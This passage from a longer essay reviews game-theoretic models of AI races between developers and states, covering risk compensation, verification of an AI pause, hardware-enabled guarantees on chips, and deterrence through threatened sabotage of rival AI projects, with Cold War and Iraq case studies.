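| 0 | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 51% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 6% |

Luck usually makes the race safer here, much as it made restraint easier in the model of Roussel and colleagues. The bottom row shows an exception. When the lead is large, a little luck sometimes lets a careless laggard win, which never happens when the better score always wins.

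Luck also weakens the finding about information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities makes the rivals' race more dangerous only if *m* is above about 6. Below that level, it makes the race safer, because laggards who discover that they are far behind stop taking risks, and this reduces the danger more than rivals who discover that they are close increase it by taking more risks.

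The exact crossing point deserves little weight. With the same values of *µ* and enmity, the formulas for a race that the better score always wins give a risk of about 49% whether or not the rivals know each other's capabilities, so the extra risk from openness in this example almost disappears again at that extreme.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled the possibility that the losing team causes a disaster, for instance in a failed test, and found that this raises the overall danger. A team has less reason to be careful when it bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness.

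### Missiles, satellites and the first bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet government might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

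The Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States was close behind and launched its own four months later, after a failed attempt in December. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme, and its rivals did not start programmes of their own in response.

These cases show that beliefs about a rival affect how fast a state builds. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because a state can build quickly and still be careful. The first atomic bomb is closer to the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American scientists could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and the project had become secret and urgent. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a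 nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but the team calculated that this was improbable before going ahead with the first test in 1945. It is therefore unclear how much safety the United States gave up, even in this case.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In these models a developer has only one chance to build the technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can wait and learn. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. A state that learns enough can eventually deploy the technology without danger, unless its rival has already won or caused a disaster.

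The low-enmity example sets enmity at 0.3 and gives each state a 25% chance per period of reaching the next level of knowledge. In one case, both states are one step short of full mastery. The weaker version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing disaster each time a state deploys it, and half the time it fails harmlessly. The powerful version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time, but it is more dangerous.

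If the powerful version has a 22% chance of disaster, both states can settle on the weaker one, because neither gains by switching alone. In the model, the race then has about a 9% chance of ending in disaster. If safety research cuts the powerful version's risk to 20%, each state would switch to it even if the other kept the weaker version. Both therefore end up using it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 21%. Researchers would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8% to make the race as safe as it was at the start.

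Economists call this *risk compensation*. Drivers who feel safer may drive faster, but here a state that speeds up also puts pressure on its rival. The effect occurs only if the states were holding back from the powerful version. Bitter rivals may already be using it, in which case any improvement in its safety helps. Stafford and colleagues therefore conclude, oddly, that sharing a small safety improvement is more clearly beneficial between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals.

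They also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In their model, a state that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can use equally powerful technology that it understands better, so the danger falls. The laggard gambles this way only when it is fairly capable and enmity is high. If it is weak or enmity is moderate, it would rather wait, and a close race is then more dangerous.

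The danger of a narrow gap therefore depends on whether the laggard learns how to be careful as it catches up. A state that catches up by stealing a finished model, for example, may gain the capability without learning how to be careful with it.

### The price of computing power

Developers also spend money on safety, and much of that money goes on computing power. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) asked how the price of computing power affects what developers do. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. More spending on safety improves the odds of avoiding a disaster, but higher performance can make those odds worse. The parameter *θ* measures this trade-off, with a 1% gain in performance reducing the odds of avoiding a disaster by about *θ*%.

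Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. Doubling the computing power for both then multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 1.19 when *θ* is 0.5, but by 0.84 when *θ* is 1.5. With this scaling, cheaper computing power makes a race between identical developers safer if *θ* is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1.

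The effect of helping only one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy makes a race safe, because the other developer can no longer compete and the favoured one is able to be careful. A small subsidy may do harm, even if it goes to the more careful developer, because the rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many sets of values, but did not prove them. They add that a very large subsidy might not work if developers valued better performance for its own sake, because the favoured developer would then have a reason to keep hurrying after its rival dropped out.

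### When punishing unsafe work does harm

All of these models are about what would make developers more careful, and none of them includes the losses from delay. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) does. In its model, careless developers work *s* times as fast as careful ones but have a probability *p* of losing everything in a setback. Two developers who take the same approach share the prize, and a careless one always beats a careful one.

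When the prize is large and close, it outweighs both the cost of safety precautions and any income earned along the way. The payoffs, as a share of the prize that careful work would earn per round, are then T = *s*(1 − *p*), R = 0.5, P = *s*(1 − *p*)/2 and S = 0. If careless work is 1.5 times as fast:

| Risk of a setback | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Deadlock |
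| 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0 | Stag hunt, trust threshold 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 | Stag hunt, trust threshold 0.18 |

Han and colleagues use *evolutionary game theory*, in which players in a large population tend to copy whoever is doing better. Careful work spreads when the trust threshold is below one half, which here requires a risk above 78%. When the risk is below 33%, both developers prefer that both be careless, and punishing unsafe work just delays something they both want sooner. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if both were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Punishing unsafe work makes them better off only in this range.

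In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021), Han, Pereira and colleagues let careful developers slow down careless ones at a cost to their own speed. If the punishment is strong enough to stop a careless developer completely, careful work prevails throughout the range where it is needed. Weaker punishment works over a smaller range. Rewarding careful developers with extra speed avoids over-regulation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) examines another solution, in which developers choose whether to pledge to work safely, and only those who break a pledge face sanctions.

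The warning about over-regulation is valid within the model, but the model includes only the developers' own gains and losses. Han and colleagues report that their results still hold if the developers share the setback, but they leave out people outside the race, who might suffer from a disaster without receiving any of the prize. A 20% risk that two companies would happily accept could be far too high for everyone else, so the 33% line is no guide to how much danger a government should allow.

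### Do speed and safety really conflict, and is there one winner?

Nearly all of these models assume that developers can go faster by taking less care, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in their case against racing. The assumption is plausible for tests that delay a release, but less so where customers insist on safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe. In their model, *θ* can be zero or negative, in which case better performance makes safety no harder to achieve.

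In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people act when safety and speed conflict, though their experiment can't show how large that conflict is in real laboratories. They paired participants in a race in which an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The baseline model's boundaries predict mostly unsafe moves at 60% and mostly safe moves at 90%. Players chose unsafe moves about equally often at both levels, which counts against such sharp boundaries, although the experiment's shorter race and smaller prize may explain part of the difference from the model.

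Players did respond to each other. In the analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Being behind was a statistically significant predictor of unsafe moves in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their planned tests found nothing, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

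The assumption of a single winner fits the AI market of 2025 and 2026 poorly. Chinese companies kept renting foreign computing power and seeking Nvidia chips while American companies were ahead, which suggests that second place was worth paying for, or at least that they still hoped to overtake the Americans. In the models, a valuable second place means low enmity, which should lead developers to take more care.

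But the market is weak evidence about a system powerful enough to give its owner lasting control over everyone else. Governments that expect such a system may behave as the single-winner models predict, long before anyone knows whether that expectation is right. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can themselves increase the danger by making a race look more decisive than it is.

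### What should rival states tell each other?

An evaluation of an AI system can reveal how dangerous the system is, how capable its developer is, or both. The models have different implications for these two kinds of information.

Evidence of danger is usually worth sharing. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, two states that wrongly estimated the powerful version's risk at 20% would both deploy it. If a shared test showed that the risk was 22%, they could both settle on the weaker version. A method that makes the powerful version slightly safer could have the opposite effect, so there is a case for moderate rivals not sharing small safety improvements with each other until these add up to a large one.

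Sharing capability data is riskier. A state that learns it is far behind may stop taking risks, but two close rivals in a decisive race may learn that they have strong reason to hurry. A state that waits to see how large the gap is will probably share only what suits it, as Khrushchev did with his boasts. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model such voluntary disclosure. They compare races in which capabilities are always open with races in which they never are, so their comparison applies best to an exchange that both states agree on before they know who is ahead.

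The case for sharing is stronger if the states have already agreed to limit their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to slow down together but can develop better systems internally before the public sees them. A longer delay before others see a new system makes cheating more tempting, as slow detection does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two states could shorten this delay by regularly exchanging data on their internal systems, if each could trust the other's reports.

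Knowing the size of the gap may also help states reach an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. According to Jensen and colleagues, the leader has a reason to offer such a pact as long as the laggard isn't too close behind.

All this favours starting to exchange data early, while progress is still uncertain and openness is more likely to reduce the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing tends to promote secrecy, so an exchange would also be easier to start early. But it may still be running when the race becomes close and decisive, and the data could then make both sides less careful unless they have also agreed on limits.

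## How much verification would an AI agreement need?

Two states that agree to limit their AI programmes still need *verification*, a way to check each other's compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why states often refuse it.

They begin by doubting the usual explanation that states avoid arms treaties because they fear secret cheating. A state that isn't arming can prove it by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they like, and inspectors cost far less than an arms race. If both sides would gain from a limit, they should be able to agree on enough inspection to make the limit work.

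States mostly arm without agreed limits. As evidence, Coe and Vaynman cite the cost of arming rather than a count of treaties. They put that cost at about 2.2% of world output in 2016, or $2.7 trillion. They add that most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In their model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each round, A either makes B an offer or takes some costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest secretly in weapons, an investment that may fail. Without inspectors, A has only its spies and satellites to detect arming. Inspectors are more likely to catch B, but they may also show A where B is weak, which would help A in a war or an arms race.

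A deal with inspectors therefore has to meet two conditions. Detection must be likely enough that B would not cheat, which Coe and Vaynman call the *transparency requirement*. Also, the inspectors must not learn so much that A would rather use the information against B than keep the deal, which is the *security requirement*.

A simplified version with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 shows how the two can conflict. If A catches B cheating, both race and B gets 1 instead of 5. B complies if the chance of detection is at least 50%, because cheating then gets it at most 3 on average. Suppose A could turn on B and get 1 plus *c* times the chance of detection, where *c* measures how useful the inspectors' other discoveries are.

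- If *c* is 3, A keeps the deal as long as the chance of detection is no higher than 67%. Any level of inspection between 50% and 67% works.
- If *c* is 5, A turns on B once the chance exceeds 40%. No level of inspection satisfies both states.

If inspectors learned nothing except whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. With perfect inspection, A would learn of a violation as soon as it began and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Until then, both sides would save the cost of arming. In the earlier example, a 22% chance of winning outright was enough to ruin any agreement because the cheater had a whole round before its rival noticed. Coe and Vaynman assume rounds so short that perfect inspection leaves a cheater almost no head start.

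Refusing inspectors also doesn't show that a state has something forbidden to hide. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman prove that without a deal, B keeps inspectors out to protect its chances in a conflict, even though A already knows that B will arm.

The model rules out deadlock because the two sides can always agree to the settlement an arms race would have produced and save themselves the expense, so some deal is always better for both than racing. Coe and Vaynman apply this even to officials who want nuclear superiority, since they should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. That is true in principle, but a government would find it hard to sign a treaty that openly made it inferior, even if it expected to lose the race.

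### Palaces, an empty cupboard and a factory exit

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence alone could not provide it, because Iraq was good at hiding its programmes. It had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected years later. Inspectors with free access could have established whether Iraq had disarmed.

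But Washington was also helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and Saddam lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Iraq obstructed visits mainly at sites like these, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, but it had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

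Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the United States mainly wanted to end the weapons programmes, but the covert campaign suggests that it also wanted Saddam gone. The case better supports their narrower claim that an innocent state can have good reason to obstruct inspectors.

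Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. France would not accept limits on armies or air forces without inspectors. Britain refused inspectors because, as the Admiralty warned in 1932, they might reveal that some British war stocks were dangerously low. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, so revealing what the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard" would have alarmed France, in addition to giving an enemy useful information.

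The negotiations over the 1987 INF Treaty show that states can sometimes reduce the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories, and decided they could not accept those terms. In the second round they proposed access to a single missile factory on each side. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made in the same plant. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals' objections to inspection served more to hide incompetence than to protect secrets.

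Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows the cases matter, but not how often fear of exposure prevented a treaty. Domestic politics may matter too. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty about a rival's politics, such as after a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

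AI seems likely to be a hard case, since Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall into the dead zone, where states need inspectors but can't safely admit them.

### A pause on AI in four payoffs

Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement may need more inspection than is safe, but they don't say how much an AI agreement would need. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimates this for the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China would pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters.

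Gan values a country's survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The two countries share that control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing while the rival pauses (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
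| Both pausing (R) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advancing (P) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pausing while the rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrations, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

The two countries first agree on how much monitoring to pay for, and then each secretly decides whether to pause or advance. If one advances and the other finds out in time, the other restarts its own programme, and both get P. Otherwise the cheater gets T. Honouring the agreement is at least as good as cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least

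(T − R) / (T − P)

which is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The same ratio is the lowest discount factor at which grim trigger sustains restraint in a repeated game. In both cases, a cheater gets a weighted average of T and P. The weight on P is the chance of detection here and the discount factor in the repeated game, where cheating is punished in every round after the first.

A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, because a cheater would gain only 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if caught. But a country that cheated anyway, perhaps because its leaders misjudged the odds, would still succeed 68% of the time.

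### Two limits on monitoring

Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and that the response window is *w* months long. The chance that a cheater escapes detection throughout the window is then e^(−*mw*), and deterrence requires

*m* ≥ ln[(T − P) / (R − P)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.032, so monitors could take up to 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

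Each country must also gain more from the agreement than it loses to monitoring. The agreement gives each country R − P, or 1.5, more than a race would, and Gan sets the loss from monitoring at 27*m* for each. Neither country will therefore accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both limits can be met only if the window is at least 6.9 months long.

With a 12-month window, the two countries would have only a 49% chance of catching a cheater in time, even if they spent their whole gain from the agreement on monitoring, which is the most they could justify. To reduce a cheater's chance of success to 10%, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. A government that insisted on near-certain detection would therefore have to reject an agreement that is workable in Gan's model.

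### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's example, one country is six months behind the other when the pause begins. If the follower secretly carried on, it would need 12 months, rather than six, to catch up with the paused leader, because 81% of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the gap stays the same. But both keep installing chips for other purposes, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up faster.

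| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | What the agreement is then worth | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

After two years, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. The window falls below the required 6.9 months at month 18.9, less than a third of the way through Plan A's five-year pause.

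If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until at least month 31.8. Gan's example assumes a 36-month pause, and after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. The agreement also ends sooner if the leader is slow to respond. It holds until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme, and until month 10.9 if it needs two.

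American officials faced an easier version of this problem when they prepared for START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. A 1989 government assessment, which Gan cites, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. By that standard, detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond.

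With AI, a fixed deadline for detecting cheating would eventually be too long. One year is short enough at the start of Gan's pause, but a country that cheats from month 12 catches up after 8.6 months. Inspectors who find its programme after ten months would meet the deadline and still be too late. Gan suggests a deadline that gets shorter as the pause goes on, or an earlier restart.

Another remedy would be to cap the number of chips each country has. In Gan's equations, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so it would stop shrinking if both countries stopped adding chips. Gan takes that growth as given. But the civilian cost of a cap would lower R and leave less to spend on monitoring.

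### How much depends on the inputs

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, and Gan calls such dates conditional boundaries. The more useful results concern what moves them.

The argument between supporters and opponents of a race depends most on T, the prize for cheating. If the other payoffs stay the same, the agreement is impossible from the first day once T exceeds about 3.9. If T were 10, deterrence would require an 83% chance of detection, and neither country would accept the verification needed to achieve that. The 32% figure will therefore do little to reassure someone who expects the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting control over everyone else.

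An agreement's prospects also depend on how closely matched the rivals are. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months using only its own research. An agreement could then start only if monitoring were much cheaper than in the main example. If the rivals had equal capabilities, a cheater would take the lead at once, so an agreement could work only if a small lead were not decisive. The agreement would hold until month 12.4 if a cheater needed 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but there would be no agreement if it needed only six.

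Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier to sustain either. Gan's payoffs assume milder risks than the scenario behind the model, in which a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause carries 2.3%. With the scenario's figures, a country that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably kill everyone. S is then higher than P, so the threat to restart isn't credible. It becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only 0.1 months.

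Safety research can also lengthen an agreement. If both countries commit to the same research during the pause and can verify that they are doing it, R rises from 2.5 to 2.6 in Gan's illustrative calculation, and the agreement extends to month 25.5. A small increase in R has a large effect because it makes cheating less tempting and gives both countries more to spend on monitoring.

The definition of a successful breakout is also debatable. Gan counts a follower as successful once it overtakes the paused leader, but concedes that in the scenario the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example if a country could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

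### What the model leaves out

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries have signed an agreement and paid for monitoring, because each does better by cheating if it expects the other to cheat. Monitoring at best turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a country does better by complying only if it is confident enough that its rival will comply too. Gan's payoffs imply how confident it must be. With the minimum monitoring, the threshold is 100%, because even a country that is certain of its rival's compliance is only just willing to comply, and any doubt makes racing the better choice.

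More monitoring lowers the threshold because it makes cheating less profitable and protects a country that complies alone. Lowering it to 50% at the start of the pause requires a 42% chance of detection, which takes up 1.24 of the 1.5 each country gains. If the countries demand this much throughout, the agreement lasts only until about month 7.

Gan's model counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the secrets it can reveal. Coe and Vaynman assume that the budget for inspectors is usually negligible and that this exposure is what matters. If they are right, Gan's price of 27*m* measures the wrong drawback of monitoring. A country pays for inspectors whether or not it cheats, so the price doesn't affect the temptation to cheat. Exposure raises that temptation, T, because a country that has learned its rival's weaknesses gains more by turning on it. If inspections raised each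 country's T from 3.2 to 3.4 and still cost the same, the example agreement would last a little over a year instead of 18.9 months.

The model leaves out false alarms, which would sometimes lead a country to restart even though its rival had kept its word. It also covers only one round of decisions at a time. Gan notes that regular renewal could make cooperation easier, as in any repeated game.

### Limits built into the chips

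Like the sensor at the missile factory, hardware built into AI chips could in principle confirm compliance without exposing everything else to inspectors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss adding a "guarantee processor" to each advanced AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could generate verifiable claims about what the chip has done and what it will do.

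Aarne and Petrie distinguish between agreements in which such chips only verify compliance and those in which the chips enforce a set of rules. In Gan's game, verification raises the chance of detection but leaves the cheater free to go ahead, so deterrence depends entirely on the rival's threat to race. A chip that blocks forbidden training runs also delays the cheater, who must break the chip or find others.

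Suppose getting around the chips takes six months, and monitors are as likely to notice this as any other part of a secret programme. A country that starts cheating at month 24 of Gan's pause begins to catch up only at month 30, and needs about four and a half more months to finish. Its rival has more than ten months to respond instead of 5.7 months, so the agreement that previously failed at month 24 now holds.

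Enforcement creates a danger because it also binds the country that complies. If its rival finds a way around the rules, that country has to unlock its own chips before it can respond. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in restarting ends the agreement eight months sooner, which could cancel much of the benefit. An agreement with enforced rules therefore needs a quick and trusted way to lift them, and that mechanism would be an obvious target for a cheater.

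Whoever controls the rules could also misuse them. Aarne and Petrie warn that a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism might let one bloc of countries restrict another's chips. Their safeguards for rule changes include requiring several approvers, letting each update expire, and keeping baseline rules to fall back on. Even so, a state would have to accept that a foreign government might be able to switch off machines that part of its economy ran on.

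Rivals could trust the chips only if they trusted the design. Experts from several countries could review an existing design, but they might miss a deliberate weakness. People have long speculated that America's National Security Agency put such weaknesses into two encryption standards. The countries could instead design the components together and justify every choice to each other.

If the blocs trust each other too little for that, they could duplicate the security parts. Every output would pass through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if they disagreed. Or each bloc could make the sealed cases for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie think duplication would be affordable if the security parts were cheap compared with the AI chip, for example if duplicating them raised the overhead from 5% to 10%.

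Production would need checking too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that independent testers examine one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. The testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there were ten. Sampling therefore works better against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, than against the theft of a finished model, which may require breaking only one device.

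Even with these chips, states would need deterrence. Aarne and Petrie expect states to keep looking for tampering and to retaliate when they find it. They also want an international body to oversee production, with staff or monitors from the member states. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector to protect secrets, but the United States infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which shows why a state might doubt an inspector's neutrality.

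### What can anyone check today?

AI's physical infrastructure is the easiest part to observe. A large data centre's power and cooling help a rival find it without its owner's cooperation, but they reveal much less about what its chips are computing.

Methods for checking the computation are less advanced. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie described their guarantee processor as a proposal and said its first versions might be improvised from existing parts. Commercial chips already contain security modules, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra offer designs that anyone can examine. But manufacturers developed most commercial modules for lower stakes and rushed to stay ahead of competitors, so the modules often would not withstand an attack by a state.

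The software and the chip's logical design are closer to ready than the sealed case. Experts can check both after someone else has made them, and could probably adapt existing ones. The case is harder because physical tamper protection is a less established science than cryptography, and nobody can prove a case secure as they can sometimes prove a program correct. Aarne and Petrie believe that a basic system could be developed fairly quickly but that a very high level of assurance would take longer. They give reasons, but they were judging technology that did not yet exist.

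Daley admits that nobody has yet shown that this kind of monitoring works against a determined government, and Gan also treats its effectiveness as an open question, so there is no measured detection rate to compare with the model's 32%. Monitoring may well reach 32% for large data centres, since a hidden one has to escape notice for months, but probably not for a small programme that improves a finished model on a few chips.

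The hardest thing to verify is that a country has no undeclared chips. Even perfect guarantee processors would not detect ordinary chips in an undeclared building. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, with national intelligence agencies looking for whatever is missing from it. The long American investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean buyer of Nvidia chips, suggests that tracing chips is difficult even for the country whose companies design them. Inspectors will have to find every ordinary AI chip sold before such a registry exists, so the later an agreement starts, the more chips they will have to trace.

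## Could threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme hold both sides back?

A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI programme without the rival's consent, which inspections and sealed chips require. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers would make such threats to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence. They would expect a rival that succeeded either to dominate them or to lose control of what it had built, so they would sabotage the project first. A state that foresees this has a reason not to try. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

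In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt expect MAIM to become "the default regime". To make it less chaotic, they recommend that states tell each other which projects they would sabotage, try mild measures before harsher ones, and open their own projects to inspection.

### How likely does sabotage have to be?

Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 10, the status quo is worth 4, and a state whose bid fails because of sabotage ends up with −2. Let *q* be the chance that the rival stops the bid. (In the stag hunt, *q* was the chance of the rival's restraint.) A bid is then worth 10(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 10 − 12*q*, and the state holds back if *q* is above one half. In general, it holds back when

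*q* > (T − R) / (T − L)

where L is what a failed bid leaves it with. Gan's condition for detecting cheats has the same form, with P in place of L.

To stop a bid, the rival has to notice it, decide to act and succeed. If each of these is 80% likely given the ones before it, *q* is 0.51, which is barely enough.

The result depends heavily on L:

| Payoff after a failed bid (L) | *q* must exceed |
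|---|---|
| 4, no worse than holding back | 1, which is impossible |
| 3, some wasted investment | 0.86 |
| −2, as above | 0.50 |
| −20, heavy damage beyond the AI programme | 0.20 |

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, think the real case is close to the first row. They argue that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed by a rival, so it may as well continue. This slightly overstates the point, because sabotage might also damage the ordinary AI industry that a state would keep if it held back. Even so, the threat of losing only the project is a weak deterrent.

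Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. It could steer that state towards less dangerous methods, or make it divert money from research to protection. These are real benefits, but they would slow the race rather than persuade states to hold back.

A threat can deter by *denial*, making an act likely to fail, or by *punishment*, making the actor regret it even if it succeeds. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that sabotage can probably only delay a project, so an effective threat would have to include punishment, which carries a much higher risk of war. A larger prize also makes deterrence harder. If T is 100 instead of 10, *q* has to exceed 0.94 when L is −2. States that believe superintelligence would bring total dominance therefore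 have a reason to sabotage a rival's project, but are also less likely to be deterred by the threat of sabotage themselves.

Holding back may also be worth less than 4, because the rival might make its own bid. Suppose a state values being dominated by its rival at −20. If holding back carries a 10% chance of that outcome, it is worth only 1.6, and *q* must exceed 0.7 to deter a bid. If the chance is 25%, holding back is worth −2, the same as a failed bid, so even certain sabotage wouldn't deter the state. Holding back is therefore safer for a state that can stop its rival too, which is a good argument for keeping both sides' projects vulnerable.

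### A line that both sides can see

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because of a clear line, visibility and attribution, and that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks all three. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, and the target can see where it came from in time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attribution doesn't matter for MAIM, because a state may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. That seems right if the aim is to stop a rival's project, but a saboteur who wants to send a warning needs the target to know who sent it.

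Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own. Research in which AI assists people would not cross it. But a state can move from assisted to fully automated research in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI's essay adds that a model built to write software will probably also be better at AI research, and that even its developers can't reliably predict its abilities. A foreign government that relies on spies will know less than the developers do.

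Abecassis also fears that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that a red line can deter even if it is vague. They point out that no state has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. This is weak evidence, since states may have had other reasons not to attack the grid. A blackout is also much easier to notice than the last step towards automated research.

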